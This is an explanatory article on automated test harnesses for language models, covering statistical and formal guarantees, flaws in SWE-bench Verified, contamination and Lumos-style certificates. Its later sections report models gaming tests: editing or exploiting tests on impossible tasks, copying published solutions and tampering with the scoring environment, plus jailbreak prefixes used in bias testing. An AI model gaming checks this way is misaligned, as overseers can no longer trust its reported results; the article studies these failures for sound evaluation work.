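# Formal test harnesses for language-model outputs: what they can guarantee and where they fall short

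## What a test harness does, and how a test differs from a guarantee

A test harness is software that gives a language model a set of tasks, collects the outputs, scores each one automatically and reports the result, usually as the percentage of tasks passed. Companies run harnesses to choose between models, to detect when a new version has become worse at something, and to decide whether a product is ready for release. The percentage describes outputs already collected, but the people who rely on it mostly care about future outputs. How well it predicts those depends on where the tasks came from and what the scoring procedure checks.

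### The four parts of a harness

Suppose an insurer has an archive of old letters and wants a model to extract the date each was written. The harness first needs tasks, each consisting of one letter, an instruction ("Give the date of this letter as year-month-day") and the correct answer, which a clerk has already read from the paper. Two hundred of these tasks make a task suite.

The next part is a specific version of the model, run with a chosen prompt and settings. A separate tool turns the letters into text if they are scans. If that tool misreads 1987 as 1981, the harness records a failure, but the score alone doesn't show where the mistake occurred. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the "evaluation harness", which runs the tests, from the "agent harness" or scaffold, the software through which a model calls tools and works in several steps. An agent's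 score always measures the model and its scaffold together.

The next part is the checker, the procedure that decides whether one output passes. Software engineers call it a test oracle, a term also used in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (Hudson, Jit and colleagues, 2024). A checker for dates should convert the output and the clerk's answer to a common form before comparing them, because a character-by-character comparison would fail "3 March 1987" where the clerk wrote "1987-03-03". Some letters also have a typed date at the top and a "received" stamp from two days later, and unless the instruction says which one counts, the checker will fail a reasonable answer. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a task. It reports an audit of one suite in which the tests expected a script at a particular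 file path that the instructions never mentioned.

What the checker looks at also matters. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, and a checker that reads only that message will pass it even if no reservation exists. Anthropic recommends looking in the database for the reservation.

A date has one right value, but if the insurer asks for a summary of the letter instead, there is no single right answer to compare the output with. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, calls such tests open-ended, meaning that many responses are correct and objective grading criteria are hard to define. Hudson and colleagues point out that deciding whether free text is correct is itself a language problem. Correctness may also not be enough,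 since a customer-service reply has to be both accurate and polite.

The usual alternative to rule-based checks is a judge model, a second language model that grades the first. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists the trade-offs. Rule-based checkers are cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they miss paraphrases. Judge models can handle free text, but their verdicts can change from run to run and they tend to favour longer answers. The International Network also worries that deciding to automate leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily. It wants them to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

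The last part, the report, gives the pass rate, which is 97% if the model dates 194 of the 200 letters correctly. Anthropic describes two common summaries for repeated attempts: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. A system that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a pass^3 of 0.75³, about 42%, and a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. Neither measure is suitable for an insurer that runs each letter only once.

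### Why a language model is hard to test

A conventional date-reading program accepts certain formats and rejects the rest, and a programmer can read its code to see how it handles each. Tang and Böhme (2025) point out in *Empirical Computation* that a prompted model has no agreed input format, and that there is no program written for the particular problem to analyse. They asked an early model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to sort lists of 15 numbers spelled out as words. It was right more than half the time in English but never in 50 attempts in Korean. Although the problem was the same, success in one wording was no evidence of success in the other.

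The insurer's letters are a narrow case, yet they come in every layout and language, some with two dates and some with none. A general assistant can receive anything a user might type, so the formal-methods firm Galois asks in *Formal methods + AI* what a representative set of inputs could even mean. Passing a test on one input also doesn't show that the model will pass on a similar one, since neural networks can respond very differently to inputs that a person can hardly tell apart.

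The outputs vary too. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then samples one token (draws it at random according to these probabilities), appends it to the text and repeats. $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the most probable token. By convention, temperature zero means always taking the most probable token, with no random draw.

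Suppose the year on a letter is smudged, and at temperature one the model gives "1987" a probability of 0.6 and "1981" a probability of 0.4. If 1987 is right, the harness will record a pass in about six runs out of ten. At temperature zero it will record a pass every time, although the model's underlying probabilities are the same. If those probabilities were reversed, it would record a failure every time. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper, cites a warning that lowering the temperature can bias the measurement, or simply move the randomness from the repeated runs into the differences between questions. If users will run the model at its default temperature, a score at temperature zero doesn't measure the performance they will get.

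Temperature zero does not reliably give identical outputs either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the differences to rounding that varies with server load. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there.

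An AI company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the computation so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the computation slower, and a separate test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

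This residual variation is much smaller than ordinary sampling variation. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that it affects only the few items on which the model is nearly undecided. Outputs can also differ in text and still receive the same verdict. In the coding experiments of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of a program at temperature zero, which differed in things like variable names and comments, and every version was correct. Still, running each task only once cannot show whether a pass is stable or due to luck.

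For some current models the question no longer arises, because the temperature setting is gone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. The same notes show how quickly models change. Between 22 September and 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched new versions in each of its main model lines and scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November. An evaluation of Sonnet 4.5 therefore describes a model that customers were due to lose. A new prompt or tool can also change a score, so a pass rate is hard to interpret, and even harder to repeat, without the version, prompt, settings and tools that produced it.

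### From a test to a guarantee

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the limits of testing long before language models existed. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he used the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Any sample small enough to test could miss entire classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

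Hillel Wayne discusses some exceptions to the remark in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If the inputs are few enough, a test can try them all. For example, a test can run the code that turns "3 March 1987" into "1987-03-03" on all 36,525 days of the twentieth century in moments, and so show that the code is correct for that format and century. The model that reads the letters can't be tested this way because there are too many possible letters.

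Dijkstra's own way out was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and to reason from its structure. For a language model this is a hard road. The structure consists of billions of numbers that came out of training, and no identifiable part of it is a date-reading procedure that somebody wrote. Galois notes that most of the methods for proving things about neural networks reach only fairly small ones. Other routes remain, such as proving something about the software around the model or about a finished output, and between a bare pass rate and a proof about every case there is room for claims of intermediate strength. For the insurer's letters, four kinds of claim are worth telling apart:

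1. The model dated 194 of these 200 letters correctly.
2. On random letters from this archive, the model gives a wrong date less than 6% of the time, with 95% confidence.
3. For this particular letter, the probability that the model gives a wrong date lies between 1% and 3%.
4. Every answer that leaves the system is a real calendar date in the form year-month-day.

The count of 194 is an *empirical result* about existing outputs, and it is correct as long as the checker is accurate. It does not guarantee anything about letter 201.

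The 6% figure is a *statistical guarantee*, a bound on a failure rate that holds with a stated confidence if the sampling was as assumed. Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, set out the ingredients. Let $D$ be the prompt distribution, the random source from which test prompts come, and let $B(x)$ be 1 if the model's answer to prompt $x$ is correct and 0 if not. The quantity of interest is the average over the whole distribution,

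$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[B(x)],$$

and the observed pass rate is an estimate of it. The confidence belongs to the procedure: someone who repeatedly drew 200 fresh letters and computed a bound in this way would get a true one at least 95% of the time. The bound is looser than the observed 3% failure rate because 200 letters could have been a kind sample. All of this refers to $D$. If the clerk took the 200 letters from the top of the pile, or if the insurer buys another firm's archive, the guarantee lapses. It is also silent about where the failures fall, and they could all be among the handwritten letters.

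*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set without there being enough evidence to tell which is better in general.

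The range from 1% to 3% covers every answer the model could give to a single letter, but it gives no information about any other letter. It is calculated from the model's own token probabilities and does not depend on a sample of outputs. If the calculation is right, the true probability certainly lies in the range, so no "95% confidence" is attached. This makes the range a *formal guarantee*, a statement proved for every case in a defined set under stated assumptions, even though it bounds a probability.

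The claim about calendar dates is a more familiar kind of formal guarantee, and software can enforce it by blocking any character that would break the pattern. It holds for every letter, including ones nobody has thought of. But a system that always answered "1900-01-01" would satisfy it. The specification, the precise statement of what counts as correct, requires only a date, while the insurer wants the right date. This difference is a specification gap. As Wayne puts it, a proof establishes conformance to a specification, not correctness. In his own essay, he wrote a specification for a function of a few lines and found, while checking the piece for errors, that the specification was wrong. A proof also depends on a trusted base, which includes the program that checked it.

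A method is *sound* if it never certifies something false, provided its assumptions hold. A sound method can still refuse to certify something true. For example, a method might certify an extracted date only when the letter contains exactly one date and the output matches it. This method is sound if we assume that a lone date in a letter is the date of writing, but it will refuse to certify many correct answers because the letter also gives the date of an accident or a birthday. Wayne describes the same asymmetry in programming, where tests miss real bugs and provers report bugs that aren't there. A method that certified nothing would also be sound, so it matters how much a sound method certifies.

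Evaluating any claim about a harness therefore requires knowing which cases the claim covers and how "pass" is decided. A claim can cover more cases but establish less about each one. The format guarantee applies to every letter anyone will send but only to the shape of the answer, while the count of 194 covers just two hundred letters but measures what the insurer wanted to know.

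## Unit tests as the judge of AI-written code: SWE-bench Verified

Code is easier to check automatically than most of what a language model writes, because the checker can run it. A unit test is a short program that calls a piece of code with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected value. Programmers wrote unit tests long before language models existed, so a harness for AI-written code can reuse existing tests. SWE-bench Verified does this with 500 repair tasks from real software projects. For well over a year, AI companies quoted their models' pass rates on it when they announced new models.

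### From bug report to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report bugs there by filing "issues", and programmers propose fixes in "pull requests", which the project's maintainers can merge or turn down. From about 90,000 pull requests, the researchers kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests with and without the rest of the change and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

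In one of them, a user of the algebra library SymPy reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The harness handles the task as follows:

1. It gives the model the user's report and a copy of the code from before the repair, but not the tests.
2. The model explores the code and writes a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add.
3. The harness applies the patch and runs the "fail-to-pass" tests, which failed before the human repair and passed after it. Here the test calls `kernS` on the reported text and checks that the right fraction comes back.
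4. It also runs the "pass-to-pass" tests, which passed both before and after the human repair. They catch regressions, meaning damage to features that used to work.
5. The task counts as resolved only if every one of these tests passes.

The median task has 51 tests to check that existing features still work, but 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check that the bug is fixed.

The best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, three per task. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task to which one of the three raised a serious objection, which removed 68.3%, and picked the 500 "Verified" tasks from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from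 16% to 33.2% on the Verified tasks, partly because they were easier. By February 2026 the best published score was 80.9%.

A pass establishes that the patched program gave the expected result on every input in the listed tests, in one particular software environment. It establishes nothing about inputs the tests don't try. The result is empirical, but it is more reliable than a pass on a free-text answer because anyone can rerun the tests on the same patch and should get the same verdict, even though the model might write a different patch next time.

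Ideally, every patch that does what the task asks would pass and every other patch would fail. In SWE-bench Verified, some tests are too weak, so wrong patches pass, and others are too strict, so right ones fail.

### A wrong function with a perfect score

An example from Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, is small enough to follow by hand. It comes from HumanEval, an older suite of 164 short programming tasks. The function should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer amounts to this:

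```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the body already produces the right answer. The second turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, and Python sets have no guaranteed order.

| First list | Second list | Correct answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
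| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first three rows are HumanEval's own tests, and the function passes them by luck. Standard Python stores a set this small in eight slots and puts each whole number in the slot matching its remainder after division by eight. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in order, but 8 lands in slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6. The fourth row, a test that Liu and colleagues added, exposes the bug.

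A tool called EvalPlus produced such tests in bulk. For each task, ChatGPT generated about 30 tricky inputs, and a program altered these to produce up to a thousand more, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. The tool then compared each model's output with that of a reference solution. The average number of tests per task rose from under 10 to 764. Fuzz tests, which run a program on masses of random inputs, and proofs can check code even more thoroughly.

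With the added tests, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Across 26 models, the largest drops were between 19% and 29% of the original pass rate, depending on how many attempts a model had. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but higher than it on the stronger ones. Of the 164 reference solutions, 18 were defective. One for recognising valid dates rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, an error that none of the original tests revealed.

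A set of tests can have full coverage, meaning that it runs every line of the code, and still miss a fault, as the first row of the table shows. Mutation testing is a more demanding check. It plants small bugs in a correct program, such as "<" in place of "≤", and counts how many the tests detect. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of cutting their large test collection down to between 11 and 14 tests per task. When they kept only enough tests to preserve coverage, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, so the smaller set missed most of the errors that the full collection had newly found. GPT-4's score fell to 82.9% with tests chosen to preserve the detection of planted bugs, and to 78.7% with tests chosen to catch the actual mistakes of other models, close to its 76.2% on the full collection.

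Coding agents that write their own tests have the same problem. *SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026) evaluated seven agents and found that their tests covered about 80% of the relevant code but scored only 26% on exposing the known defects.

### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

Adding tests is harder for SWE-bench, because a repair can touch several files of a large project. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on both the human repair and the model's patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were inadequate. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in its inputs, x and y. The original test had gaps in both at once, and a patch that passed it crashed when only x had a gap.

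They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. They also found faults in the harness code that reads the log to see which tests passed. It had garbled the list of tests for more than half of the Verified tasks. With both problems fixed, 345 patches that had counted as correct turned out to be wrong. On the Verified leaderboard, 11 of 45 entries changed rank, as did 18 of 44 on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks. The scores changed little, with the leader's falling from 55.0% to 53.6%.

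*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found far more by having a language model write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to reject them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, the new tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

That 20% depends on what counts as wrong, which a vote among three language models helped to decide. One new test, which gives a database tool a numeric password, rejected 25 patches, although the paper's summary of the task description doesn't mention numeric passwords. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites lower figures from two earlier studies. One, a manual analysis, found that 12.75% of an early agent's patches were wrong but passed, and the other found that an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong. Somewhere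 between 8% and 20% of the passes in a SWE-bench score are probably undeserved.

### Why OpenAI stopped using the suite

Strict tests cause the opposite error. The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covered 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

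- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details of the implementation. One test file for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. A SymPy task describes one bug, but the human repair had fixed three, and the tests cover them all.
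- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole suite. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the 500 if all the others are sound, which is still above the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. In that case, a model with no inside knowledge of the tasks would be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

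The tasks and their solutions are public, so they can end up in the text on which companies train models, a problem known as contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the suite. Each model reproduced the human-written repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen those tasks, though it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

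Contamination and strict tests make each other worse, since remembering a name helps most when a test requires an unstated one. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of unstated names in another suite, SWE-Milestone. Parts of a program whose tests depended on an unstated name failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts whose tests did not. Leaving out the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of the models.

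OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer suite with longer tasks. After later auditing that suite too, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A project may not want a patch even if it fixes the bug. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. To see how consistent their judgements were, METR also gave them 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had merged years before.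 The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

METR therefore expressed the models' results as a percentage of this human baseline. After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In others, the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, which the tests should have caught.

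The comparison is a little unfair to the models. A human contributor would normally get comments and try again, while each model had one attempt. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and none of the models is current. Still, the study shows that passing the tests and being ready to merge were quite different standards for these patches.

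The other 31 patches had failed the tests. They covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of them. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but the sample is small, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

The wrong patches described so far were unintentional mistakes, but a model can also exploit the tests. When a company trains a model on coding tasks, the model attempts each task many times, and the training process reinforces whatever led to a pass because it has no other measure of success. A function that checks whether a number is prime earns the same reward as one that only stores the answers for the numbers in the tests, and the second may be easier to write. A model that can read the tests while it works can take the same kind of shortcut without further training, or edit the tests.

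Faulty tests add to the problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a suite for training coding agents. Agents wrote alternative repairs that followed each task's description. According to the audit, the tests in 1,091 tasks reject valid solutions. Training on these tasks penalises correct work and rewards guessing which solutions the tests accept.

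It is usually hard to tell from a pass alone whether the model took a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem with tasks that no solution following the description can pass. The researchers used a language model to alter the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a suite of programming puzzles, so that the tests contradicted the description. In the "one-off" version, a test that required f(2) to be 4 now requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also checked that the original human-written fix failed the altered tests. The instructions told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so every pass broke the instructions.

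GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Its rate on the conflicting puzzles depended heavily on the prompt. It passed 92% when told to pass all tests and 1% when told to stop and report faulty ones. A similar change of prompt on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks only reduced the rate from 66% to 54%. These are models from 2025, and current ones behave differently. But a pass rate can still include work that breaks the instructions, and it is impossible to tell how much from the rate alone.

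### Repairs to the harness

Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to almost zero, but the models did worse on the ordinary tasks, where reading the tests is legitimate and helpful. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped the models from editing the tests, but it did not prevent the other shortcuts. Letting the models hand an impossible task to a human reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Using a second model to look for cheating worked less well, catching between 42% and 65% of cases on the SWE-bench tasks.

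SWE-bench hid its tests from the start, but that is weak protection when the solutions are on GitHub. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Their revised harness lets the agent connect only to the model.

They also separated the scoring from the agent's workspace. The old harness ran the tests in the environment the agent had just used, and a script that tampered with that environment got full marks without changing any of the project's code. The new harness copies only the patch into a fresh environment and runs the tests there. The result therefore depends only on the patch, though isolating the scoring doesn't make weak tests stronger.

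Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours examining the flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. When an engineer added a missing requirement to a task description, a second engineer who had not seen the original solution had to solve the task from the new description and pass the hidden tests. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, just over half of them because of faults in the grading setup. The engineers discarded 33 weakly tested tasks rather than write new tests for them. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain. The best models' earlier failures evidently had a lot to do with the suite, which now can't separate those models except on a subset of 51 hard tasks.

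Avoiding contamination requires unpublished tasks. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), working engineers wrote 100 new tasks, 76 of which remain secret. Nearly half the tasks come with deliberately lazy or deceptive patches that the checker must classify correctly before anyone uses it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%. Outsiders can't inspect the secret tasks for the kinds of flaws that audits found in public suites. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its leakage checks and the hidden requirements in its tests.

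### Why tests remain worth running

Despite these faults, it is hard to find a better everyday checker than unit tests. They take few resources to run and apply the same standard to every patch. By contrast, METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted. Unlike a low grade, a failed test also identifies an input on which the program went wrong, and a programmer can rerun it to see whether the program or the test is at fault.

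Tests are especially good at catching regressions. The program's old behaviour provides the expected answers, so nobody has to write a new specification, and the same tests can run after every change. This matters more as agents make long series of changes on their own. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the one before. The agents completed 95% of requests given individually but only 51% in chains. They stopped as soon as their own tests passed, and later requests built on mistakes those tests had missed. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time. When an outside check flagged a failed request once and the agents could try again, the completion rate in chains rose to 59%, and mistakes repaired this way no longer harmed later requests.

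## Statistical certificates from randomly drawn prompts: Lumos

A score on SWE-bench Verified measures performance on a fixed list of 500 tasks. To get a statistical guarantee beyond such a list, a tester defines a prompt distribution, draws prompts from it independently, has a checker pass or fail each output, and uses the number of passes to bound the pass rate across the distribution. For pass-or-fail results, the work described here mostly uses a formula that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934.

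### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose a model fails on $x$ of $n$ prompts. Nobody knows its true failure rate, but a high rate would make such a small count unlikely. The upper bound $\bar p$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\, \bar p^{\,k} (1-\bar p)^{n-k} = \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ the bound has 95% confidence. If the true rate were above $\bar p$, a sample with this few failures would turn up less than 5% of the time. For the insurer's 6 wrong dates in 200 letters, the equation gives 5.8%, hence the "less than 6%" in the earlier example.

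A matching equation for $x$ or more failures gives a lower bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the two-sided version, which puts $\alpha/2$ in each equation. For the letters, the resulting interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. The method's real confidence is never below the stated level, and it doesn't rely on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when failures are few.

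When there are no failures, the sum has only one term:

$$(1-\bar p)^n = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar p = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

After 300 passes in a row, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, the bound after n passes is close to 3/n. The table shows how many passes in a row a tester needs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed at 95% confidence | Passes needed at 99% confidence |
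|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more prompts, while certifying a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. A single failure among 300 prompts raises the bound to 1.6%. A tester who wants to allow for one failure needs 473 prompts to get the bound below 1%. The tester has to choose the number of prompts in advance, because the formula doesn't hold if they keep drawing prompts until the bound looks good.

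### Writing the prompt distribution as a program

The formula is simple, but it is harder to define a random source of prompts that resemble what a user would send. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a small programming language for defining such sources.

A Lumos program starts from a graph, a set of items (nodes) with links between them. In a medical graph the nodes are drugs and diseases, and the links record which drug treats or endangers whom. The program picks a random piece of the graph, called a subgraph, and puts the names from it into a sentence with gaps. For example, metoprolol treats hypertension and is risky for people with asthma, so a subgraph with these three nodes yields the question "Which drug treats hypertension and is contraindicated for asthma?" The subgraph also supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key. (Other drugs fit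 the description too, but the test is multiple-choice.)

The same approach works for images. This slightly simplified program tests whether a model that can read images knows when a car should brake in the rain:

```
estimateProb 0.05 200 "Clopper-Pearson":
    obstacle := sample({barrier, empty road})
    image    := draw_scene(car, obstacle, hard rain)
    reply    := model(image, "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?")
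    correct  := "yes" if obstacle = barrier, otherwise "no"
    toEstimate(reply = correct)
```

The top line specifies a 95% interval from 200 runs. In each run, the program picks an obstacle at random, a driving simulator draws the scene, and the last line records whether the model was right. The programmer can make some nodes more likely than others.

A run can also be a whole conversation. In one safety test, the program walks through a graph of related dangerous questions, asks three in turn, and records a pass only if all three replies are safe. Later replies depend on earlier ones, but the runs are still independent because each conversation counts as one observation and the next starts from scratch.

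One of the properties that Chaudhary and colleagues certified concerns right turns. The simulator shows a road that is clear for the turn, and the program asks "Is a right turn possible?", so the correct answer is always "yes". Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, was right 83.2% of the time in clear weather. In hard rain it was right 6.0% of the time, or in 12 of 200 scenes, which gives an interval from 3% to 10%. With 95% confidence, then, the model is wrong in at least 90% of the rainy right-turn scenes that this program generates. (A score of 83.2% isn't possible with exactly 200 scenes, so one of the reported figures must be slightly off, but the gap between the two weathers is far too large for this to matter.)

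It is debatable whether this is a critical safety failure, as the paper calls it. The model's mistake was to answer "no", in one case because visibility was poor. Many people would call that overcautious rather than dangerous, and a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored perfectly. The interval is a valid statement about how often the model answers "yes", but whether that measures safety depends on the specification. The braking test is more worrying. Another model, Llava-1.5-7B, was right in only 19% to 30% of the clear-weather scenes, which is worse than chance. It replied that the road was clear when shown a barrier straight ahead.

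In these tests the models always chose the most probable token, so the intervals don't apply to other temperature settings. The next section covers bounds on all possible answers to a single prompt. Lumos can also combine such bounds into one for a whole prompt distribution.

### Earlier certificates for bias and knowledge

Lumos generalises several tools that each certified one kind of behaviour. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, LLMCert-B. It uses groups of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a request to complete a sentence about a male engineer and the same request about a female engineer. LLMCert-B puts the same random prefix before every prompt in a group, for example a mixture of instructions from known jailbreaks (texts written to make a model ignore its safety training). A bias detector then compares the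 replies.

GPT-4's replies were unbiased 99.9% of the time after the original version of one well-known jailbreak. With random mixtures built around that jailbreak, the certified range for the rate of unbiased replies averaged 80% to 96%, so a fixed test with the original jailbreak would have missed most of GPT-4's bias. For Mistral-7B, the average range was 22% to 42%, although all its replies were unbiased without a prefix.

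The certificates are fairly coarse. Each uses 50 draws, and even 50 passes out of 50 only show that the true pass rate is at least 93%. The test produced 250 certificates for each model and type of prefix. At 95% confidence, up to a dozen or so of each 250 could be wrong, and nothing indicates which. The test also counted a refusal to answer as unbiased.

QuaCer-C, later renamed LLMCert-C, tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a text (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024, *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*). It follows a random path through a graph of facts and asks the model for the item at the end. The checker accepts any of that item's recorded names. The prompt includes a short text on every item along the path, in shuffled order, and sometimes a distractor. For example, a question that starts from a paracetamol overdose might include a text on vomiting. In the experiments,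 models did consistently worse with this kind of noise. The work appeared at a conference in 2026 as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*.

Fresh random prompts also reduce the contamination problem that damaged SWE-bench Verified. A model may have seen the underlying facts in training, but it is unlikely to have seen the particular combination of question, texts and distractors. However, each certificate covers only one distribution of prompts. The general-knowledge experiments used 50 distributions, each built around a fixed starting point in the graph, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

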